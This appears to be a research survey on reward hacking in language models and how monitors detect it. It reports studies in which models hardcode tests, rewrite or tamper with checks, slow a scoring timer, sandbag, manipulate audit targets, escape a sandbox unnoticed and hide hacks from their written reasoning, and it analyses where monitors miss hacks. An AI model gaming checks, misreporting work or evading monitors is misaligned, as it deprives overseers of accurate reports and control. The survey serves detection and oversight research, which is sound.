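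Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a model whose success in training conceals failure elsewhere. The model answered as one of two characters: "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or "Bob", who did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. In another version the labels were years. Training on questions labelled 2025 left performance poor on those labelled 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not improve performance on 2027, so updating such a model each year would not prepare it for the next.

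*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a less contrived case. Fine-tuning on well-behaved examples increased the rate of misaligned answers on related questions, but broad alignment tests showed no considerable increase. For one Llama model, the rate on privacy questions rose to 31.2%. None of these experiments measures how common goal misgeneralisation is in practice. Shah and colleagues say the same of their own examples, many of which they designed to demonstrate the problem.

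### Whether it belongs among reward hacks

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't count as reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition, since a reward identical to the true reward can't be hacked. The remedy also differs. A more accurate reward function would not have helped the CoinRun agent, which needed different training levels.

The argument for including goal misgeneralisation is that observers often can't tell it from reward hacking. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it saw mostly innocuous questions in training, where "be informative" and "be helpful but harmless" earn the same reward. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured the bad answer, and the answer would look the same in either case. *Superintelligent Agents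 Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can also occur together, and that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent might learn to pursue the reward signal itself, which matches the intended goal until the agent can interfere with the signal.

Goal misgeneralisation seems best treated as one possible cause of hacking rather than a type of hack. The CoinRun agent gained nothing by missing the coin, so counting its failures as hacks would make a hacking rate meaningless. But learning the wrong lesson from correct training labels can lead a model to game tasks, as GPT-4o-mini did after being trained only on honest solutions.

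### Hacking as a habit that spreads

Hacking can generalise beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026), models could either solve a number puzzle or manipulate the program that tested the solution. When 1% of the example solutions used for fine-tuning were hacks, models learned to hack, and later reinforcement learning amplified the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that training models on some exploits made them use other exploits more often. GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

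The most important study of this kind is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). "Emergent misalignment" means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the design, which they later reproduced:

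1. The researchers taught a model about certain hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where the hacks worked.
3. Once it had learned to hack, they tested it on unrelated matters, such as whether it would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

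The models that learned to hack also became misaligned on the unrelated tests. Anthropic then gave them standard safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the original effect remained on some agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks. A developer who ran only chat tests would have concluded that the misalignment was gone.

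A different remedy is inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate hacking with misbehaving. This reduced the misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its commercial Claude models.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to other models. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on four open models. Most learned to hack, but this didn't reliably lead to wider misalignment. One of the worst cases, a version of Olmo 7B, misbehaved at an average rate of 12.8% over six tests, but nearly all of that came from the test about framing a colleague, where the rate was 65%. A comparison model that could not hack had also become somewhat more misaligned. In one condition, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned after learning to hack. The synthetic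 documents also raised misalignment in two models before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found.

Dubiński and colleagues show how such a disposition can go unnoticed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless chat and programs with hidden security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python strings, a cue that resembled the flawed code, the rate was 22.3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, an evaluator would need 12 independent answers with the cue and more than 700 without it.

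Inoculation can itself create such cues. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to identify as Hitler, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. Some also did when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and the effect was weaker when models trained on their own outputs or on reasoning, as Anthropic's models did. Even so, an evaluator who hasn't seen the training data is unlikely to guess the cue.

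### Searching for hidden dispositions

Automated audits try to find such cues by having one language model question another. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to hardcode the test cases of impossible problems and present the result as a complete solution. They also trained the targets not to confess. An auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

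The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing.

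Auditors often missed a behaviour even when their tools found evidence of it. For the model that hardcoded test cases, a tool that reads internal features found several related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The scoring was also lenient, since one correct guess in ten counted as success. Every target model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

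*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes another tool, SURF, which starts from a written description of a failure, such as ignoring instructions. SURF then tries combinations of prompt features, concentrating on those that reliably produce the failure. It helps find the context in which a model fails, but only if someone has already thought of that kind of failure.

Anthropic also encountered reward hacking when it tried to train better auditors. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, October 2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models. The first reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were, and the second was a pass or fail on targets with a hidden behaviour written into their system prompts. The auditor hacked both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. It tended to pressure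 targets into confessing under the first reward, and became aggressive and manipulative under the second.

Rosu and Wang had more success when they had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and used targets with no hidden behaviour for half of the training. The auditor then shifted towards controlled experiments, varying one scenario after another and comparing the target's responses. Its audit quality reached 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false accusations was 99.6. A judge can also be fooled, so the quality score alone is weak evidence that the hacking had stopped. The auditor's skill also carried over to the *AuditBench* models, which is stronger evidence because their hidden behaviours are known.

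## Measured detection rates by type

Reward tampering should be easier for monitors to catch than padding, because it often leaves a changed file behind, while padding leaves only the padded answer. Two benchmarks from 2026 report results by type, and both seem to confirm this, though they are weaker evidence about types than they look. In TRACE, language models did much better on edited tests than on code stuffed with comments. In RH-Detect, most models did best on reward tampering.

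### How TRACE scores a detector

To build TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write coding conversations. They asked for hacks that a reader could find only by following several turns, and for honest conversations that resemble a particular hack and take some effort to recognize as honest. Three software engineers checked the results and rejected about a fifth, leaving 268 conversations with a hack and 249 without. On average, the engineers rated the difficulty of judging a conversation 2.5 out of 5, where 2 means a few minutes of reading and 3 means about a quarter of an hour.

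Six language models that were current in January 2026 then classified the conversations, singly or in groups of five or ten, by whether they contained hacks. GPT-5.2 did best, with a "Detection Rate" of 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. The paper's introduction describes the 63% as the share of all hacks that GPT-5.2 detected, but the methods section defines Detection Rate as a macro F1 score.

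An F1 score combines precision $P$ (the share of correct flags) with recall $R$ (the true-positive rate):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Macro F1 is the average of two such scores, one for finding the hacks and one for finding the honest runs. With TRACE's mix of hacks and honest runs, some imaginary monitors would score as follows:

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest runs flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
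| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Very cautious | 12% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Flags most things | 80% | 80% | 0.46 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Cautious | 35% | 0% | 0.63 |
| Middling | 63% | 37% | 0.63 |

So a score of 45% is worse than tossing a coin would earn, and it could come from a monitor that misses seven hacks in eight or from one that flags nearly everything. Other results suggest that the models were too cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but caught very few hacks, and the models unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the honest conversations. (The groups contained varying shares of hacks, so the table is only a rough guide to the 63%.)

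### Comparing several runs

In a common training method, a model attempts each task several times and learns from the attempts that earned more reward than the others. A monitor could read these attempts together, so Deshpande and colleagues tested detection on groups of conversations as well as single ones. Going from single conversations to groups of five improved detection more than going from five to ten. Claude Opus 4.5 improved most, with a Detection Rate 34 points higher on groups of ten than on single conversations.

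The models also got steadily better at identifying the kind of hack as the share of honest runs in the group rose from 25% to 90%. Comparison therefore works best while hacking is still rare. A model that has thoroughly learned a hack may use it in every attempt, which leaves the monitor no honest run for comparison.

TRACE may understate the value of comparing conversations. Its scenarios were meant to be distinctive, so the conversations in a group mostly concern different tasks, and attempts at the same task should be easier to compare. But the experiment may also exaggerate the benefit, because the only detection prompt in the paper asks the model to compare trajectories and pick out the outliers. If the researchers also used this prompt for single conversations, the model had nothing to compare each conversation with.

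When every current run contains the same hack, an auditor can compare them with runs from earlier in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an auditing agent that did this. It sampled answers broadly, picked out a suspicious habit, found the stretch of training in which the habit spread, and narrowed that stretch to find when it began. The agent succeeded in three of four case studies, mostly on hacks with a visible pattern, such as a repeated phrase or template. An auditor who looks mainly at the end of training can also tell that hacking occurred, because the habit is often widespread by then, but can't reliably tell when it began.

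### What the gap between syntactic and semantic hacks measures

TRACE's best-known finding is that models struggle to detect semantic hacks, which subvert the purpose of a requirement. Scores, averaged over the three group sizes, ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 on syntactic categories such as test modification, and from 0 to 0.4 on semantic ones such as style manipulation and information leakage.

However, these scores are "Match Rates", which Deshpande and colleagues define as F1 scores for naming the right category once the detector has flagged a hack. The detector described the hack in its own words, without a list of categories, and another language model judged whether the description fitted the label.

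The gap in Match Rate between syntactic and semantic hacks is mainly evidence about how well models name the type of hack. Suppose an agent copies a worked example from the task description, which is labeled information leakage. A detector that flags the conversation but describes the problem as hardcoding has caught the hack, yet it gets no credit on Match Rate. Conversely, a detector that misses nine padded programs and correctly describes the tenth could have a high Match Rate for padding.

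Even this reading is uncertain, because the published figures don't quite fit the definition. For single conversations, Deshpande and colleagues report a Match Rate of 61% for GPT-5.2 in one place and 35–41% for all models in another. This may be because the lower figures count missed hacks as mismatches. If the category scores also count them this way, they partly measure detection.

Naming and detection are probably related, since a model that can't identify what is wrong with a program has less basis for flagging it. The prompt may also have contributed to the gap. Its examples of hacking included editing tests and hardcoding outputs, which belong to the categories where the models did well, but not padded documentation or copied hints.

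Deshpande and colleagues report that people, unlike the models, did well on both kinds of hack. This is weak evidence that semantic hacks are easy for people. The only annotators the paper describes are the three engineers who decided which conversations stayed in the benchmark, and they rejected more of the subjective ones. If they also provided the human comparison, it partly tested them on hacks they had already recognised. They also sometimes disagreed about whether a hack was present, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

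### Why the models missed hacks

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 random trajectories for each model to find out why detectors failed. Detectors often trusted the people and agents in the conversation. They treated a user's satisfaction as proof of honesty and tended to clear an agent that openly admitted its code was inefficient. Even with a more directed prompt, they still dismissed badly built programs as poor engineering.

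Saxena, a developer of Hodoscope, a tool that helps people review agents' trajectories, also reports that monitors frequently accepted sophisticated justifications from agents that had hacked. Saxena suggests that agents and monitors may reason alike because their training is similar.

When detectors succeeded, they usually quoted the offending code and worked out what it would do. For example, one noticed that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values. They also considered what an honest solution would have looked like.

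Asking a second model might not help much, because the three best models agreed on 90.9% of trajectories and so must have made many of the same mistakes. Asking the same model again would not help with tool abuse, such as searching the web for a finished solution. The models gave the same answer every time in that category, even though their Match Rates were low.

### RH-Detect's results

Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive language models as monitors. The main test used 5,021 examples from six of RH-Detect's eleven sources, excluding any longer than 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC over all sources combined, at 0.962. The next table gives accuracy by type for the four stronger detectors with full coverage and for GPT-5 Nano, the weakest.

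| Type | Examples | Four stronger detectors | GPT-5 Nano | Where the examples come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | 334 | 98–100% | 58% | Countdown-Code |
| Output style gaming | 2,261 | 91–95% | 66% | Two sets of short tasks |
| Deception | 407 | 90–92% | 90% | MALT |
| Evaluation gaming | 1,976 | 79–92% | 86% | TRACE and several others |
| Environment exploitation | 43 | 54–72% | 79% | TRACE and MALT |

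These figures include honest examples, such as half of the tampering set, so they are not the share of hacks caught. The environment exploitation figures are also very uncertain. With 43 examples, an accuracy of 72% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%.

The order also depends on the detector. GPT-5 Nano did worst on tampering, where the other detectors did best, and did better than any of them on environment exploitation.

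The four stronger detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, where agents use tools over many turns, than on the other sources. The share of hacks they caught was also 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues note that TRACE and MALT differ from the other sources in several ways at once, including length, types of hack and labelling.

### Type or data source?

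The tampering result comes from one hack in one small environment, Countdown-Code, which Khalifa and colleagues built. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for the expression and another containing the check, and it returns both. The hack is to rewrite the check so that it always passes.

Quan and colleagues labelled a response as a hack if the returned test file was missing a particular line, which checks that the expression uses the right numbers, so a text search for that line would score 100%. In the version of the task that *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used, the instructions tell the model to return the test file unchanged. Any edit therefore breaks an explicit rule, and good language models unsurprisingly detect it. OpenAI's o3 also tampered with its reward when it replaced a timer, but RH-Detect does not show how often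 these detectors would catch a trick like that.

Countdown-Code also allows a less blatant hack, in which a model leaves the check alone but changes the target in the other file to a number it can easily reach. Quan and colleagues' rule would classify this as honest.

The style-gaming examples are also fairly easy to detect. Many come from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short tasks whose prompts state a flawed scoring rule. One asks for a recommendation letter and says that the score depends partly on the number of positive words, so a monitor that reads the prompt can check for excess positive words. Someone checking an ordinary padded essay has no stated scoring rule to work from.

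Evaluation gaming is the best type for separating the two explanations because it has many examples, from several sources. Quan and colleagues don't report its accuracy by source, but their other figures allow an estimate. All the deception and environment-exploitation examples come from TRACE or MALT. Subtracting these from the results for the two sources leaves TRACE's evaluation-gaming examples, plus at most 12 examples from MALT.

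| Detector | Evaluation gaming, TRACE | Evaluation gaming, other sources | Reward tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 76% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74% | 91% | 99% |

Within evaluation gaming, the source makes a difference of 17 to 25 points. Outside TRACE, two of the three detectors were nearly as accurate on evaluation gaming as on tampering, and the third was about 8 points less accurate. Most of the apparent difference between the two types therefore comes from TRACE. (TRACE also contains different kinds of evaluation gaming from the other sources, so some effect of type may remain.)

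By the same calculation, most of the drop on tool-use sources also comes from TRACE. These three detectors were 91–92% accurate on MALT's deception examples, only 1 to 5 points below their accuracy on the sources without tool use, so using tools over many turns can't be the whole explanation. The length limit removed about a quarter of the selected MALT runs, so the result does not show that monitors stay accurate on very long runs.

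A separate experiment supports this. Quan and colleagues measured how well a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, detected hacks in each source, then trained it on the other five sources and tested it again. Its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.94 on MALT, but only from 0.72 to 0.74 on TRACE.

### Why the studies disagree about subtle hacks

RH-Detect reports over 90% accuracy on style gaming, while TRACE's results, taken alone, suggest that models can hardly recognise a padded program. The results differ partly because TRACE scored whether models could name the hack, while RH-Detect scored yes-or-no verdicts. The hacks also differ, and a letter full of superlatives, written for a prompt that rewards them, is much easier to spot than a few empty comments in a long coding conversation.

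The difficulty of detection depends just as much on the honest examples. TRACE's honest conversations imitate hacks, so a detector can't rely on surface features. School of Reward Hacks mostly pairs a hack with a good-faith answer to the same prompt, and the two are usually easy to tell apart.

The two studies also report different results on the same conversations. RH-Detect includes all 517 conversations from TRACE, and its three best detectors with full coverage judged roughly 72–75% of them correctly when shown one at a time. With TRACE's mix of hacks and honest runs, that corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.7. In the TRACE study, GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 on single conversations, and 0.63 even when it could compare conversations in a group.

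The gap plausibly comes from the prompts, since these cheap models are unlikely to be so much better than GPT-5.2 at reading code. Quan and colleagues' prompt lists a wider range of misbehaviour and asks how likely it is that the user would want the conversation flagged. This lets the detector flag a hack that looks like poor engineering without deciding whether the agent cheated. TRACE's hacks are still harder to detect than those in most of the other sources, but its 45% probably understates what models can detect in a single run.

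Detection can be far worse on a different sample. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged trajectories without any record of how the reward was computed, and only 36% of its verdicts were correct. By majority vote over three attempts, it flagged 35% of the hacks and 62.5% of the honest runs. This is worse than guessing, so the honest runs in this sample must have looked more suspicious than the hacks.

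### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether the type of hack itself affects detection, researchers would have to vary only the type and hold constant the tasks, the agent, the information the monitor sees, the monitor's instructions and the false-positive rate. They would also need honest runs that resemble each type of hack. An early study by Shihab and colleagues covered six types but used a separate detector for each, so any difference in detection between types could have come from the detectors.

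Detection rates can differ between models simply because the models hacked different tasks. This explains most of the gap in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), where monitors seemed to catch some models' hacks more often than others'. On the 70 tasks that every model had hacked, the monitors caught each model's hacks about equally often. *hacktrace* (2026) likewise concludes that tests of a hacking monitor must control for the problem being solved.

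Countdown-Code would suit a controlled comparison of detection rates for two types of hack. Khalifa and colleagues trained one model whose hacks nearly all rewrote the check, and another whose hacks all changed the target. Both types earn full reward without solving the original puzzle. A researcher could give a monitor examples of each for the same puzzles, along with honest solutions.

Such controls can also remove part of what researchers want to measure. If tampering is easier to detect because it usually leaves a changed file, matching the types for visibility would hide that difference. To measure which hacks monitors miss in practice, researchers need a representative sample of each type as agents commit it. Controlled comparisons can then help explain why detection rates differ.

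Comparisons within a single dataset give some evidence that detection depends on the type of hack. When Bercovich and colleagues rewrote agents' reasoning to hide what the agents intended, detection fell most for the hacks that look most like legitimate work.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. An agent must match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. In one set of scripted examples, a run with either cheat got a perfect score with only half of the work done, and so did an honest run with several mistakes. A monitor can't tell these runs apart by the score or by the gap between the score and real progress.

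Kezendirane also tested a third cheat, which no prompt mentioned. The agent adds orders that nobody asked for and completes them, which raises the completed share. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all 10 scripted examples of the two known cheats and raised no false alarms on 10 honest runs. It flagged none of 5 runs with added orders, and none of 25 more in a repeat. It usually described the extra orders correctly but did not treat them as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

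This difference may be due more to familiarity than to type, because the prompts described the first two cheats but not the third. It also shows that a high score on one kind of hack guarantees little about performance on others, since the same model was right on 99.7% of RH-Detect's tampering examples.

A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, appeared to do better. Given the full record of each run, it flagged all 25 runs with added orders in the repeat and none of the 25 honest runs that resembled them. However, it justified its verdicts with events that never happened. When Kezendirane added a structured summary of the changes in each run, the model also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs.

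## How detection depends on what the monitor can see

A monitor can't detect a hack that left no trace in the record it reads. That record may contain only the agent's final output, or it may also include the commands the agent ran and their results, the reasoning it wrote, or its internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text). More evidence usually helps, but it can also cause false alarms, as it did for the small model in Kezendirane's experiment.

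### The final output

A monitor can detect padding, flattery, hardcoded answers and invented results from the final output, because these hacks are part of what the agent submits. It can also detect edited tests if the agent returns them with its code.

A detector that checks for the right features can do well with only the finished files. In *hacktrace* (October 2026), the open model Qwen3-8B solved programming-contest problems in up to three turns, with prompts that permitted shortcuts. In one version it could edit the tests, and in the other it could only read them. A simple statistical model using 22 features of the finished code and tests had an AUROC of 0.985 on new problems, calculated within each problem and then averaged. Qwen3-8B itself, prompted to act as a monitor without any examples, scored only 0.785.

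The statistical model had two advantages in this comparison. It had trained on thousands of labelled shortcuts of the same kinds, and GPT-5.4 had assigned the labels after seeing the final files and some of the same features the model used. But in a blind audit of 305 runs, human reviewers agreed with 97% of the labels, so the labelling alone doesn't explain the high score.

A monitor that sees only the final output can't tell whether the agent copied a correct answer. It also has less information when a model stops explaining its answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In some of the examples the researchers examined, the explanation in the final answer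 shrank or disappeared as the number of loops increased.

### Actions and tool outputs

A record of commands and their results also shows how the agent reached its answer. Even if the final answer is right, the record can reveal that the agent opened a leaked file, skipped a step or altered a timer. Integrity checks catch some of these actions without a language model. A monitor that reads the whole record can also detect tricks that nobody thought to check for.

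A record of the agent's commands is less helpful when the same action could be honest or dishonest. If an agent submits a crude forecasting program, a monitor can tell from the commands that the agent wrote it, but not whether the agent believed it was good enough.

A monitor can miss reward hacking even when the evidence is plain. In one run from METR's MALT dataset, an agent that was supposed to make a program run faster instead slowed down the clock that the scoring program read. The submitted code contained the change and a comment describing it as a trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0, and its output included the claim that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

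Newer models are also getting better at acting without triggering a monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In one test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to a news account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

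An action monitor caught nearly all the sandbox escapes that required the most complicated operations, and most of the escapes it missed were simpler. Escaping a sandbox isn't reward hacking, but detecting either one from actions poses the same difficulty.

Records also help only if the agent can't alter them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that recent incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. Rein argues that the systems that store and display such records are critical to security, and that developers should now protect them accordingly.

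### What the written reasoning adds

To test how much an agent's reasoning helps monitors, METR hid it from them. Its MALT dataset, released in October 2025, contains 10,919 runs by 21 models, and 4,426 of the runs include reasoning. Besides reward hacking, the dataset covers deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging.

| Behaviour in MALT | Best AUROC | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Effect of hiding the reasoning |
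|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 87% | Little difference |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.91 | 78% | Clearly worse detection |

METR explains that hacking requires an agent to act, and its actions usually appear in its code or commands. Underperformance may not appear there, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. In one run, an agent instructed to sabotage only evaluations considered whether its task was an evaluation, decided that it wasn't, and did the work properly, so only its reasoning contained anything to detect.

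The explanation is convincing, but the dataset's design exaggerates the contrast. The underperforming agents were prompted to underperform and to avoid getting caught in their code or outputs. Another model then edited their reasoning so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". This left clear admissions in the reasoning and as little evidence as possible elsewhere. METR also had too few reward hacks with visible reasoning to rule out a moderate effect.

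Bercovich and colleagues found a larger effect in *Terminal Wrench* (April 2026). They had GPT-5.4 score three versions of each hack for suspicion and compared the scores with those for 2,352 legitimate runs.

| What the monitor could read | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and original reasoning | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions and reasoning without mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
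| Actions and tool outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC barely changes while the share of hacks caught nearly halves, because the drop in detection is at low false-positive rates, where a monitor of real agents would have to operate.

Removing mentions of hacking from the reasoning lowered AUROC most for algorithmic simplification (by 0.04) and constraint loopholes (by 0.03). An honest agent could also submit a crude method or take a specification too literally, but it would have less reason to replace a system tool. In the first two cases, a stated plan to get past the verifier is therefore often the best evidence of a hack.

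The effect also varied with the agent. With all commentary removed, the monitor's AUROC was 0.88 for hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.95 for GPT-5.4. Bercovich and colleagues suggest that some models' hacks are easier to recognise from actions alone. But the monitor was itself GPT-5.4, so it may be better at recognising hacks like its own.

The comparison has a flaw. The honest runs have the same average suspicion score, 0.18, in all three rows, which implies that they kept their commentary throughout. In the last row, the monitor was therefore comparing hacks without commentary to honest runs with it. The fall to 44% reflects both the loss of evidence and this difference in style, and it isn't clear whether the difference raises or lowers the figure.

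The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A fall of 0.05 in AUROC could easily go unnoticed in MALT, where the estimate for o4-mini alone ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. In addition, METR hid only the reasoning trace, whereas Bercovich and colleagues removed everything the agent wrote except its tool calls.

The kinds of hack differed too. The agents in *Terminal Wrench* were told to look for ways past the verifier, so their reasoning was likely to discuss doing so. The hacks in MALT arose without prompting, and METR found many of them by looking for odd scores or keywords that suggested hacking, which favours conspicuous cases. Seeing an agent's reasoning probably helps a monitor more than MALT suggests when hacks resemble honest work, and less than *Terminal Wrench* suggests when agents hack without being told to.

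### Hacks that the reasoning never mentions

A model can carry out a plan without writing it down if the plan is simple enough. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives a coding example. A model may need pages of reasoning to discover that a problem is too hard for it, but the decision to hardcode the test answers can be simple enough to make without written reasoning. The written reasoning is necessary for the work but doesn't reveal the hack. If the hack itself takes many steps to plan, the model has to work some of them out in writing.

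*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern in earlier experiments. Models often reveal their intent when a hack requires several steps and some exploration, but in more direct cases they frequently hack without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) helped draw attention to this problem.

The amount models can do without writing anything down is growing quickly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) scored reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on difficult benchmarks. By December 2026, according to the same news account of the UK institute's report, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong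 competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Models can presumably also carry out more kinds of hacks without a written plan.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a test for hacks that the reasoning conceals. It relies on the fact that a shortcut is usually easier than the task. A model that already has the rewarded answer may still write a long and plausible derivation, but it doesn't need the derivation. This reasoning-effort test measures how much of it the model needs. (The researchers call the test TRACE, but it has no connection with the benchmark of that name.)

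1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
2. At each point, force the model to answer immediately.
3. Record the average proxy reward of these early answers.
4. Plot the reward against the share of reasoning the model was allowed to use, and measure the area under the curve.

If $\bar R(x)$ is the average reward after a share $x$ of the reasoning, the score is

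$$\int_0^1 \bar R(x)\,dx.$$

A model scores about 0.2 if it reaches the answer only after 80% of its reasoning, and about 0.9 if it could have given the rewarded answer after 10%. Wang and colleagues flag any response that scores above the model's average from before training, when they assume the model was not yet hacking.

The researchers trained small models on maths and coding problems with deliberate flaws. In one version of the maths task, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. The researchers identified answers that depended on this number by replacing it with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. On a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way, the reasoning-effort test had an F1 score near 1, while a much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On coding problems, the test scored about 0.6 and the larger model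 scored below 0.1.

The monitors in this comparison were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and stronger ones would probably narrow the gap. The Qwen monitors did better when the leaked hint needed some calculation, because the monitored model then had to write out its work. The effort test complements these monitors because it works best on shortcuts too easy to require any explanation.

The test can't be applied to a model that skips its reasoning, as one of the models did. It also works only when an honest solution requires written reasoning. If a model doesn't need written reasoning to solve a problem, it can give the right answer after 10% of that reasoning without taking any shortcut, and the test will wrongly flag it. The same can happen when a model reasons for longer than an easy problem requires. GPT-6 Astra can solve harder problems without written reasoning, which would weaken the test,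 at least on the problems it can solve that way.

### Internal activations

A monitor with access to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, can read them even when the model writes nothing about its hack. It usually does this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from the activations of one or more layers. A probe could in principle detect any hack that the model represents differently from honest work, even if the model's actions look ordinary. It is less likely to help if the model represents the two alike, as when it has learned the wrong goal and pursues it just as it would the right one.

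*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes for whether a model considers a solution correct and whether it expects the solution to earn reward. A solution that the model considers wrong but expects to pass is a better candidate for a deliberate hack than one it considers correct. The probes could therefore help find deliberate hacks among the cases that monitors classify as poor engineering.

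In *hacktrace*, the best detector that reused activations from when the agent wrote its output had an AUROC of 0.987, hardly better than the 0.985 for a detector that used features of the finished files. Detectors that ran the model again and read the new activations reached 0.990–0.998, but took about ten times as long. Combining reused activations with the file features gave 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Activations helped most when the agent could not edit the tests, so there was no altered test file to find. They also allowed earlier detection, as the 0.987 detector already had an AUROC of 0.949 when the agent had written three quarters of its last turn.

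The study's most useful finding concerns the labels used to train detectors. Suppose an agent rewrites the tests in ten runs, but its program passes in only one. In the training data for a detector of successful exploits, that run is labelled a hack and the other nine are labelled honest work.

This is close to what happened when Qwen3-8B could edit the tests. Only 333 of the 2,478 attempted shortcuts in the test set counted as successful exploits, meaning that they passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones.

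| Detector trained on | AUROC for all attempts | AUROC for successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.96–0.998 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Successful exploits | 0.13–0.65 | 0.88–0.99 |

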